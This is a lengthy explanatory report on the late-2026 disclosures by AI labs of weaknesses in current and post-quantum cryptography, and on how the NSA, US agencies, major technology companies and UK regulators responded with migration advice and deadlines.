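CIRG advised organisations to continue the migration, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It recommended the highest security level that each application can support, and hybrids whose parts rest on different mathematics. The advice on hybrids is most useful against quantum computers when both parts are post-quantum, such as ML-KEM with HQC, which NIST picked as a backup because it doesn't depend on lattices. The group also wanted NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are somewhat slower or larger.

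### How two findings became one story

The lattice papers seemed to explain two weeks of rumours. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes false claims on social media that somebody had broken RSA. Nadim Kobeissi, one of the cryptographers who had opposed using ML-KEM alone in TLS, posted that he had seen a "very significant" result but that it did not concern RSA.

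On 30 November, Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that Elon Musk had heard that an AI lab might have cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining such claims. The same article included news from Reuters that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption. Tangermann said it was unclear whether the rumours and the announcement were related.

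The Guardian was right when it reported on 28 November that AI labs were withholding significant cryptographic findings. The papers turned out to be theoretical, so readers had reason to think the story was exaggerated, and Martin's headline on 1 December, that the discovery was no threat, was fair to the lattice papers. But on 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. These were the undisclosed weaknesses, which Zvi and later the companies distinguished from the lattice papers.

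| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Cryptography concerned | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new standards | Some cryptography already protecting the internet |
| Publication | 30 November | None by 5 December |
| Outside assessment | Public assessments by CIRG and Ryan | No public technical assessment |
| Quantum computer needed | Yes | The companies have not said |
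| Effect on the new standards | No practical break; somewhat less long-run confidence | None, according to the companies |

A bank that mixed the two up might, for example, believe AI had broken post-quantum cryptography, postpone migrating to it, and keep using older methods for longer, including those with the undisclosed weaknesses.

### The joint statement of 5 December

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed their involvement on Saturday 5 December in the joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted. They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the US government and since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public" and had nothing to do with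 the lattice papers. They also did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

The companies also said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Organisations therefore have to change the algorithm, or perhaps its key size, rather than install a patch. Somebody else could have found the same flaws earlier and kept them secret.

The statement omits almost everything a security team would want to know. The companies named no algorithm or key length, and they didn't say how much computing an attack would take or whether both had found the same flaws. They expressly withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the flaws merely weaken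 the mathematical assumptions or break them completely. Outsiders can only guess which schemes are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Valsorda's guess that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

Withholding the dates may keep rivals from working out which model found the flaws, and therefore how capable a model must be to find them. But without the dates, defenders can't tell how long the companies took to report the flaws or how long the government has known about them, so they can't check whether the reporting was done "promptly".

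Johnson infers from the statement that neither company is close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. That may be right, but the statement doesn't establish it. "Not an immediate threat" would also fit an attack that is still too expensive to run, one that works only on certain keys, or a practical attack that the companies believe nobody else has. These possibilities differ greatly in how urgently they require a response.

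The companies' plans for their own systems are a better indication of how seriously they took the findings. They moved the completion of their migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due sooner. That gave them less than seven months, whereas government deadlines for the quantum threat ran to 2035. The companies had not yet completed this plan, and few banks could match its schedule. Unlike banks, AI companies have no payment terminals in shops, although they still depend on suppliers for certificates, hardware and some of their software.

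The companies said they had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they were increasing the safeguards on both commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The internal safeguards fit with Chen's reported instruction, since an employee or an intruder with access to an unreleased model could do more harm than a member of the public using a weaker one.

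### Publication or secrecy

Defenders need details of a flaw to decide what to replace first. Suppose a bank uses elliptic curves to agree keys with customers' phones and RSA to sign its payment orders. If the flaw is in elliptic curves, the bank should start with the connections that carry sensitive records. If it is in RSA, the payment orders become more urgent, though longer keys might keep them safe for a few years if the flaw affects only short ones. Without these details, the bank has to treat everything as urgent, even though its team can replace only a few systems at a time.

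The same details help attackers, who can usually act faster. A researcher who finds an ordinary software bug tells the manufacturer privately and often allows about 90 days for a repair before publishing. That works because users can install the repair soon afterwards, but here the repair is a migration that takes years. If the companies published a working method, an attacker could start using it the same week, and no reasonable waiting period would protect a bank with ten-year-old terminals.

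So the case for keeping the methods secret is strong, but the case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker. Most of the internet depends on RSA and a small number of elliptic curves, so an attacker with a good enough model could test them all. According to Birch, the HAWK attack cost around $100,000 in computing time. If a search of similar size were enough for each candidate, testing five would cost $500,000, which an intelligence service could easily afford. The undisclosed weaknesses may have been much harder to find, and the attacker would need a model close to the unreleased ones, but hiding the names doesn't affect access to such a model.

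However, naming the algorithm would also prompt hundreds of academic cryptographers to look for the flaw, many with AI tools. Some would probably publish what they found, and the companies would then have revealed the method indirectly. An announcement might also lead to rushed replacements and the mistakes that Ryan warned about. These are reasonable grounds for waiting a few months, but they weaken as other developers catch up, and the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". If OpenAI and Anthropic did find the same flaw independently, a third group could presumably find it too.

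Secrecy also makes it impossible for outsiders to check the companies' claims. Independent cryptographers could examine the mathematics in the lattice papers and estimate how hard an attack would be. For the undisclosed weaknesses, the public has only the word of two companies that sell the models involved and of governments that have released no technical evidence. Johnson describes the disclosure as "messy and confusing" and says that increasingly dire speculation filled the gap. Some organisations also knew more than others. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, as saying "we were briefed on something". A small bank or an unpaid maintainer of cryptographic software had to rely on the public statements.

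Some critics would prefer that AI companies not do this research. Anthropic and OpenAI replied that people come to trust systems that survive repeated attempts to break them, and that finding flaws early gives defenders time. They cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is sound but incomplete, because defenders benefit only if the finder tells them enough to act on. The promised safeguards could also hinder outside cryptographers, whose requests to test a widely used system may look much like an attacker's.

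CIRG urged the AI labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt had taken. Evidence that a strong model had spent weeks on an algorithm without finding anything would help whoever has to choose a replacement. But only a few algorithms are in wide use, so a full list of the ones that resisted would reveal the ones that didn't. The companies could avoid this by reporting only on the post-quantum standards, which they say the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect. They have partly done so with the lattice papers. They gave no date for publishing the details on the older cryptography, and no condition, such as a certain level of migration, that would lead them to publish.

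## The US government's call to replace encryption sooner

The US government had begun replacing its own encryption before AI companies reported any weaknesses. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in June 2026, and a purchasing rule for classified and military systems was due to start on 1 January 2027. Both were responses to the threat of quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, urged operators of classified and military systems to speed up, and gave AI as a new reason. The same day it joined two other agencies in telling the public that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

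### Deadlines set before the AI findings

Executive Order 14412, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires federal agencies to switch high-value assets and high-impact systems to post-quantum key agreement by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. High-value assets are systems or data that the government has singled out as especially important, and high-impact systems are those where a breach or failure could do severe harm. A database of tax returns would probably be covered. Switching key agreement first makes sense because spies may already be recording encrypted data to decrypt later.

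News reports disagree about the order's deadline. Otto wrote that it moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that it gave agencies until 2035 to finish. The year 2035 doesn't appear in the order, which sets no date for ordinary systems. It comes from a 2022 presidential memorandum, which made it a government-wide goal. The order therefore brought the date forward by four or five years for the most important systems.

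Several of the order's other deadlines fall on 19 December 2026, 180 days after Trump signed it. By then NIST has to start a trial migration of some of its own systems, and procurement officials have to propose a rule for contractors. The rule would give contractors until the end of 2030 to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, but it won't bind them unless the government makes it final. The order depends on available funding, and outsiders can't use it to sue an agency that misses a date.

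A shortage of approved products could hold agencies back. Before an agency can rely on a cryptographic product, NIST's validation programme must confirm that it meets federal standards. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, reported in *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) that only 16 post-quantum implementations had the current certification in September. Trump's order directed NIST to speed up the process, again by 19 December, but the institute saw no sign of that happening.

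The order's 2030 and 2031 dates don't apply to national security systems, meaning the government's classified and military networks. A separate committee of government officials sets the rules for those. The NSA (2026) summarised the committee's requirements in a press release on 1 October, five days before OpenAI published the October papers. From 2027, new commercial equipment for these systems must be "capable of supporting" quantum-resistant algorithms. By 2030, agencies are to phase out older systems that can't support them.

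The NSA's list of approved algorithms for these systems is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, or CNSA 2.0. For general use it allows only the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An ML-DSA signature of that size takes up 4,627 bytes, nearly twice as much as one from the smallest version. Otto reports that new purchases must *use* quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, but the NSA's October wording is less strict. It would allow the army to buy a radio in February 2027 that still used an old method to reach older radios, as long as it could also run the new one.

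In late October, official plans were still based on the threat from quantum computers. On the 21st, NIST approved its final guide to the migration, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which calls the old algorithms "quantum-vulnerable".

### The advisory of 2 December

The NSA (2026) addressed its advisory to the "owners, operators, and vendors" of national security systems. In the accompanying press release, it said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use, a reason it had not given in October. (The release calls them "SI companies", because the Trump administration refers to AI as "Super Intelligence".) The NSA put this threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Edoardo Persichetti,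 a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto (2026) that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) lists the advisory's six actions in order, starting with a cryptographic inventory. Valsorda quotes the instruction to record the algorithms each system uses for key agreement, signatures and certificates, and to look for any the NSA has not approved in CNSA 2.0 or its predecessor, CNSA 1.0. The examples include the older signature algorithm DSA and every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA does not say anyone has broken or weakened the algorithms it names, and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems. But some are widely used by websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies, so many readers outside government found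 their own encryption on the list.

John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, told gHale that organisations should also inventory the algorithms they used in the past and ask whether anyone has already stolen data encrypted with them. For example, a hospital whose encrypted backup was stolen in 2022 can't re-encrypt the thief's copy, but it can work out which patients to warn if the algorithm is broken.

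Next, the NSA wants operators to move their TLS connections to version 1.3 with approved settings. TLS 1.2 allows the browser to encrypt each session's secret with the server's long-term RSA key, so anyone who later obtains that key can read every such session they have recorded. TLS 1.3 creates fresh keys for each connection, so the upgrade can help even before an organisation adopts any post-quantum algorithm. *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* (2026) quotes the claim that the upgrade "often delivers immediate risk reduction". Engineers also designed the standard hybrid key exchange for TLS 1.3, so the upgrade has to come first. Operators still have to turn on ML-KEM or a hybrid afterwards, because a server can run TLS 1.3 with elliptic curves alone.

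The third and fourth actions are for organisations to set up certificate authorities that sign with post-quantum algorithms, then use them to replace old certificates and re-sign software. Shachar Hirshberg, chief executive of Artemis, told gHale that 95% of the certificates the company saw across its customers still used 2,048-bit RSA and that none was post-quantum.

As a stopgap for infrastructure that can't use ML-DSA yet, the NSA advises using at least 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for root certificates, in guidance quoted by Valsorda. It accepts 2,048-bit RSA only where old equipment requires it. By NIST's ratings, 3,072-bit RSA takes about 65,000 times as much work to break as 2,048-bit RSA using the best published method on ordinary computers, but a large enough quantum computer would break both.

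The last two actions deal with equipment. Operators should update software and firmware to run post-quantum algorithms, then deal with whatever they can't update. They might replace a device, put a gateway in front of it, or keep it temporarily and monitor it. The NSA also asks for "live detection" of weak cryptography still in use. Monitoring software can do part of this without decrypting anything, because two computers opening a TLS connection identify their key-agreement method in unencrypted messages. But TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, so to find weak signatures the operator has to connect to each server and inspect its certificate.

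In the press release, the NSA singled out devices whose start-up program checks a signature with a permanent key. It told buyers to put CNSA 2.0 in their contracts, budget for replacing hardware where necessary, and make sure new equipment has enough memory and processing power for later algorithms. This advice may matter most because it prevents a problem that no later update could fix.

### Who has to comply

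The NSA wrote that owners of national security systems "must" prioritise CNSA 2.0, but the committee's policy already required this, and the press release set no new date. For everyone else, the advisory is only advice. Valsorda notes that it uses the term "PQC" (post-quantum cryptography) throughout and mentions CNSA 2.0 in a footnote as the version for national security systems. A shop or charity that follows the advice can therefore use the smaller and more widely available versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

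| Who | What they have to do | By when | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers of new national security systems | Choose equipment that supports quantum-resistant algorithms | From 2027 | Binding policy |
| Owners of old national security systems | Phase out equipment that can't support them | 2030 | Binding policy |
| Agencies with other high-value or high-impact systems | Switch key agreement | 31 December 2030 | Executive order |
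| The same agencies | Switch signatures | 31 December 2031 | Executive order |
| Federal contractors that the rule covers | Comply with NIST's standards | 31 December 2030 | Needs a final rule |
| Other private organisations | Follow the NSA's six actions | No date | Advice |

Trump's order also directs agencies to help the owners of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure plan their migrations, but it doesn't require those owners to migrate. Regulators of particular industries, including finance, can impose their own requirements.

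### A calmer statement on the same day

The other statement of 2 December came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The three agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They assessed, "in consultation with these technology companies", that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They still wanted industry and government to upgrade "expeditiously".

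Many readers struggled to reconcile the two messages. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

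The R Street Institute said the urgent headline of the NSA's announcement didn't match its list of tasks, which would take months or years. Some of the tasks must also be done in order, since an agency can't issue new certificates until it has a new certificate authority. The institute supports the migration and welcomed the extra pressure, but called the tone "slightly alarmist". It wanted agencies to read "immediate" as an instruction to start at once, with money, staff and an inventory. An agency that tried to finish at once would install algorithms on equipment that can't handle them and cause outages.

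Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, was more concerned that the government would not say which encryption had weaknesses, and that the experts who could have explained the situation stayed quiet. Soghoian, who works on privacy and security policy, called panic "an expensive way to do major IT upgrades". He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and he thinks NIST should speak for it instead of the NSA. NIST sets the civilian standards, but its statement came out on 3 December, a day after the others. The NSA is an awkward choice because it also reads foreign communications, and a flaw that endangers Americans' data might help it do that.

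Officials responded to the confusion with reassurance but very little new detail. On 5 December the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued a statement on the same day as OpenAI and Anthropic. Caputo and colleagues describe this as a coordinated effort to calm fears about encryption. The companies' statement settled who had found the weaknesses, but it mixed reassurance with urgency, as the agencies had. Tsai records that British officials had given a similar message on 3 December.

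Specialists at a post-quantum cryptography conference in Amsterdam that day saw less of a contradiction. The organisers had added a panel at short notice, and *'Don't panic'* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the advice of IBM specialist Zygmunt Lozinski: "Don't panic. Build a plan. Execute the plan." Lozinski also told the audience to pay attention when the US, British and German agencies all called for action. His colleague Michael Osborne said that organisations have to practise swapping algorithms, even though it is painful and costs money. IBM sells help with this work, so it gains if customers take the warnings seriously, but its experts' advice is close to what R Street recommended.

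At the panel, Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group estimated that the whole transition would cost a company 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. A company that spends $200 million a year on IT would pay $5 million to $10 million in total. Bobier called it "a silent upgrade", which is hard to sell to a board because customers notice no difference when it works.

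### Whether both messages can be true

The agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. Their statement allows for a threat that is immediate but limited to a few targets, or widespread but some years away. If an attack cost $10 million per key (an invented figure; nobody has published the real cost), no criminal would spend that to read one shopper's order, but a foreign intelligence service might well spend it on the key that signs software for fighter aircraft. That key's owner would have an urgent problem even if the risk to the public was almost zero.

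Mosca's rule shows that time can have the same effect. If a defence agency's secrets must last 25 years and its migration takes 4, an attack 10 years from now would still expose the last records protected by the old encryption for 25 + 4 − 10 = 19 years. The agency should hurry even though the attack is years away. An online shop whose data matters for 3 years, and whose hosting company can change the encryption within a month, would have nearly 7 years to spare. "Urgent" is the right word for agencies like this one, which the NSA was addressing, but an exaggeration for shop owners who read about it in the news.

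So the two messages are compatible. But the agency's calculations would have given much the same result in September, when quantum computers were the main worry. If the AI findings made the danger more urgent, the deadlines should have moved forward. OpenAI and Anthropic did move theirs, to the first half of 2027. Keenan Skelly, who runs Divergent Labs, told gHale that the NSA's guidance was old and "What's new is the clock", and the three agencies wrote that the administration had "further accelerated this effort". Yet on 2 December reporters were still giving the federal deadlines from June, which were three or four years later than the companies'.

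Officials may not have set an earlier date because they think the weaknesses are less dangerous than the word "immediately" suggests, or because they doubt that agencies could meet one, with so few certified products to buy and so many steps that have to happen in sequence. The NSA's other actions make complacency unlikely. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the agency had already imposed a shutdown on the AI labs' cryptography research and had proposed rules for future work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". Halting research may prevent further discoveries, but it doesn't protect anybody from the weaknesses the companies have already found, so the shutdown is weak evidence of how soon an attacker could use them.

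More seriously, organisations couldn't tell which message applied to them. Like the defence agency, a hospital has records that must stay secret for decades, and like the shop, it has a website that its supplier can update in a month. It doesn't know whether the weaknesses affect the encryption on either. The sensible course is to make the cheap changes at once, such as moving to TLS 1.3 and turning on hybrid key exchange where suppliers support it, and to replace expensive equipment on a schedule, starting with whatever protects the longest-lived secrets.

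An organisation could also write an emergency plan, which costs far less than a migration and would be useful whichever algorithm turned out to be weak. At a post-quantum cryptography conference in Amsterdam, a speaker asked the audience whose organisation had a plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic curves. Nobody raised a hand, according to The Straits Times.

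## What the large technology companies said and changed

Late on 2 December, hours after the NSA published its advisory, eight technology companies endorsed the government's call: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Together they make the most popular browsers and phones and run much of the world's cloud computing, so their updates reach people who don't read NSA advisories.

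In Anthropic's two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the eight companies "strongly support" the US guidance that organisations should move to NIST's post-quantum algorithms "as soon as possible", and say they are "working to support" organisations and governments in making the change. They gave no date and promised nothing about their own products. YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) notes that the companies also didn't say which of them, if any, had reported discoveries to the government, a question OpenAI and Anthropic settled three days later.

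The most useful part for buyers may be the choice of algorithms. Eight companies, several of them competitors, still backed the NIST standards two days after the lattice papers raised questions about ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A bank that orders ML-KEM equipment now has less reason to fear that browsers and cloud providers will choose a different algorithm.

### Matthew Prince's remarks

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, gave more detail than the joint statement in an interview on 1 December, the day before the government's warning. He told Nolan (2026, *‘This isn’t over’*) that AI would make some hard mathematical problems much easier and force changes in cryptography. He thought history books might call the result "post-AI cryptography". He also said that none of the breakthroughs AI labs had announced so far would compromise modern encryption, and that any result that did would need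 careful review before publication.

The next day Prince confirmed on X that Cloudflare had received a briefing and called its subject "a big deal". According to YAC News, he said the briefing did not concern the lattice papers. Tsai quotes his advice on what to worry about: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." That covers almost all public-key cryptography in use before ML-KEM, so the advice works as a planning assumption but doesn't help anyone decide which systems to fix first.

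Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*, reports that many people accused Prince of fearmongering and that Cloudflare's shares rose 15% on 3 December. The company stands to gain because it sells protection to websites and has offered post-quantum encryption for years. But it also shortened its own migration deadline that day, which costs money and is better evidence that Prince meant what he said.

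### What the companies had already deployed

The change all eight companies endorsed was already well under way for key agreement. In 2022, Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key agreement for all the websites it serves. Chrome and Edge have supported it since version 131 and Firefox since version 132, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*.

In April 2026, just over 65% of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum key agreement. By early December the figure was 73%, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). At that pace, about one percentage point a month, the remaining 27% would take until early 2029. It would probably take longer, because the last people to switch tend to be those whose old phones no longer get updates. The figures cover only Cloudflare's network, which may be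 ahead of websites that run their own servers.

Apple began protecting iMessage with the PQ3 protocol in 2024. PQ3 combines elliptic-curve cryptography with Kyber, the design that NIST turned into ML-KEM, and repeatedly changes the keys during a conversation so that a thief who steals one key can read only some of the messages. In 2025, iOS 26 extended hybrid key exchange to the TLS connections of apps that use Apple's standard networking software.

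Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have mostly supplied tools for other people's programs. Microsoft added ML-KEM and ML-DSA to Windows in 2025, and Oracle added them to Java, a programming language many banks use. Amazon added ML-KEM that year to connections with its cloud service for storing customers' encryption keys. Developers still have to write or update programs to use these tools. In August 2025 Microsoft was aiming to finish its own migration by 2033, two years before the US government's general goal. The joint statement included no new date for customers of Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

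### Why certificates lag behind

GeekRadar notes that the connections in Cloudflare's 73% figure still rely on certificates that use the old cryptography to prove which website the visitor has reached. Someone who can forge signatures could therefore still pose as a customer's bank on a café's network, agree a valid post-quantum key with the customer's phone, and read everything the customer types.

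In an earlier post about its business network products, Cloudflare said moving to post-quantum signatures was less urgent because nobody was known to have a quantum computer that could forge existing signatures. That reasoning is weaker if AI can find a way to forge them on ordinary computers. The AI findings therefore strengthen the case for new signatures more than the case for new key agreement, which organisations already had reason to adopt quickly.

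Size is another obstacle. A typical connection to a website carries five signatures and two public keys, since the server has to show who it is, who vouched for it, and that its certificate appears in public logs. These take up about 450 bytes with a 256-bit elliptic curve, but 5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA. ML-KEM, by comparison, adds about 2,300 bytes. A server commonly sends around 14,600 bytes and then waits for the browser to confirm that they have arrived, so the ML-DSA signatures and keys alone would cause an extra delay before the page loads, which visitors might notice on a slow connection to another continent.

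Switching to new signatures also requires more organizations to cooperate. Sharon Goldberg, a product director at Cloudflare, says in *Cloudflare Follows Google, Sets 2029 Deadline To Go Quantum-Proof* that for encryption "we only need to upgrade the TLS client and the TLS server", meaning the browser and the website. For signatures, the authorities that issue certificates also have to change, and browser makers have to approve the new authorities.

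Browser makers and Cloudflare plan to avoid the size problem with Merkle Tree Certificates, which the IETF is still standardising. An authority puts the records for many websites in a shared log and computes a 32-byte fingerprint of each. It combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one is left. The authority and a second trusted party sign this last fingerprint, and browsers can download it in advance.

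For a log of about a million websites, the pairing takes 20 rounds. A bank's certificate therefore needs only 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, for the browser to recompute the log's final fingerprint and confirm that the bank's record is in the log. With one ML-DSA signature and one public key, the total is 4,372 bytes, less than a third of the 14,724 bytes above. A browser without the advance download still needs a longer certificate that includes the large signatures.

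### Chrome's deadline in March

Google plans to reject some of the old certificates without waiting for the new ones. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that from 15 March 2027 the company intends Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve. Anyone who visits a site with an affected certificate after that date will see a full-page warning.

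Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted about one in four still-valid certificates as coming from such an authority. Nearly all of these will expire before the deadline, and most sites will get a suitable replacement at their normal renewal. The replacements must come from authorities that use RSA or the larger curve P-384 all the way up to the root. Like the NSA's advice on root certificates, this is a stopgap and not a migration to post-quantum cryptography.

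Chrome will check the certificate authorities' keys but, for now, not the websites' own. This order is sensible because someone who worked out an authority's secret key could issue certificates for any website, including those that had never used P-256, while someone who worked out a single website's key could pose only as that website.

Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google didn't explain why it had singled out P-256. Google could simply have applied the NSA's warning list to the web, since P-256 is the only curve on that list that public website authorities may use. Many readers will instead connect the choice with Valsorda's guess that 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than experts thought. The deadline is a little more informative than the choice of curve, because Google gave the whole web 102 days even though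 the NSA's rules don't bind ordinary websites.

### Which dates moved

| Commitment | Date before October | Date in December | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google completes its own migration | 2029 | 2029 | Repeated |
| Chrome rejects authorities that use P-256 | None | 15 March 2027 | New |
| Cloudflare completes its own migration | 2029 | End of 2027 | Brought forward |
| Cloudflare starts issuing post-quantum certificates | Early 2027 | Early 2027, with a target of being ready by the end of March | Mostly repeated |

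Google had set its 2029 target in March 2026 because of progress in quantum computing, and Cloudflare matched it in April. In August, Google's cloud division added an earlier deadline of 2027 for protecting data against "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks (Mascellino, 2026, *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*). After the NSA's advisory, the division repeated the 2029 target in *Moving to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) and said there was "no immediate crisis". Customers who read about the 2029 target in December could easily have mistaken it for a response to the AI findings.

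Cloudflare (2026) said that it had moved its deadline for post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027 because AI-accelerated research had made the change more urgent. Post-quantum website certificates account for little of the change in schedule. Cloudflare already planned to issue them before OpenAI released the October papers, as Zorz (2026) reported on 30 September in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*. Under the April schedule, which PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Fast-Tracks Plans to Defeat Q-Day Threat* describes, visitors' connections were due to get these certificates by mid-2027. The products that Cloudflare sells for companies' internal networks were due in early 2028 and everything else by 2029, so most of the extra work in 2027 will be on these later items.

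GeekRadar cautions that being ready to issue a certificate does not mean browsers will accept it. Cloudflare has completed a pilot with Chrome but still needs approval from Chrome's programme for post-quantum authorities. Cloudflare will also require its critical suppliers to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography. A software firm that sells to Cloudflare may therefore face a deadline even though neither the NSA nor the joint statement set one for it.

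OpenAI and Anthropic, which found the undisclosed weaknesses, also brought their dates forward, and Cloudflare had received a briefing. Knowing the details may partly explain the three companies' early dates. They are also younger than Microsoft or Oracle and have fewer customers running twenty-year-old software, which makes an early date easier to promise.

### What customers still have to do

Suppose a medical clinic runs its booking site on its own server and routes visitors through Cloudflare. A patient with an up-to-date browser gets post-quantum key agreement on the connection to Cloudflare without the patient or the clinic doing anything. Cloudflare can upgrade only its own end of the connection to the clinic's server, so the clinic, or whoever manages the server, has to update the software there and turn on hybrid key exchange.

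Cloudflare Radar offers a free test that connects to any web address and reports whether the server supports post-quantum key agreement. If the clinic enters the address that patients use, the test will check the connection to Cloudflare's server and pass, so the clinic needs to enter an address that leads directly to its own machine. In September, Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) introduced a feature that shows customers how much of their domain's traffic uses post-quantum encryption.

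Meeting Chrome's March deadline should take less work. According to Hurst, the clinic's certificate authority or hosting provider will normally handle the replacement. The clinic should still check if somebody installs its certificates by hand, or if it has a mobile app that accepts certificates from only one named authority, which might reject the new one. Google also encourages site owners to stop using P-256 for their own server keys, though Chrome won't enforce this yet. The deadline doesn't apply to the private authorities that many organisations run for staff logins and internal systems, and nobody outside the organisation will replace those certificates.

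Cloud customers may also have to update their own programs when Amazon or Google upgrades a service. The provider can't update a payroll program that a customer wrote ten years ago, or the card reader at a clinic's front desk. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud sets 2029 roadmap for quantum-safe shift*, reports that Google Cloud's customers have until 2029 to test the new controls.

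## The United Kingdom: the Bank of England, the financial regulators and the cyber agency

Between 19 November and 3 December 2026, British authorities urged banks to replace their encryption sooner but didn't change any deadlines. The Bank of England, the country's central bank, oversees the main payment systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and oversees markets. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the whole country on computer security but can't fine banks or give them orders. It is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

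### The regulators' advice of 19 November

On 19 November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published "effective practices" for dealing with AI and cyber risk. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) notes that these are non-binding and not part of the regulators' formal expectations. The practices mostly concern software flaws, which attackers with advanced AI may be able to exploit within hours or days instead of weeks or months. The regulators therefore want firms to look for weaknesses continuously, starting with internet-facing systems and working inwards, and to install patches automatically where they can.

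Automatic repairs would not help much if the mathematics behind RSA failed, because a bank would have to replace the algorithm across many systems. Continuous searching would be more useful because it could keep a cryptographic inventory up to date. The regulators warned that advanced AI tools can give different results when a firm repeats an assessment, so staff have to check the output. If a bank asked such a tool to list every use of RSA, it might get 900 entries on Monday and 940 on Tuesday, and would have to find out which list was wrong.

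In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of the most advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. Firms also reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October than in all but one month of the previous five years. That count covers incidents of every kind, so it is not evidence that anyone was breaking encryption.

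The regulators published draft guidance on cyber resilience the same day and invited comments until 26 February 2027. The draft explains how existing rules apply to cybersecurity and adds no new ones, according to *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026). It mainly addresses banks, building societies and insurers, but the regulators also want payment firms, electronic money firms and investment exchanges to follow it. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules." The regulators kept to that approach over the next two weeks, while their warnings about encryption became more urgent.

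### What the Bank said before the NSA's warning

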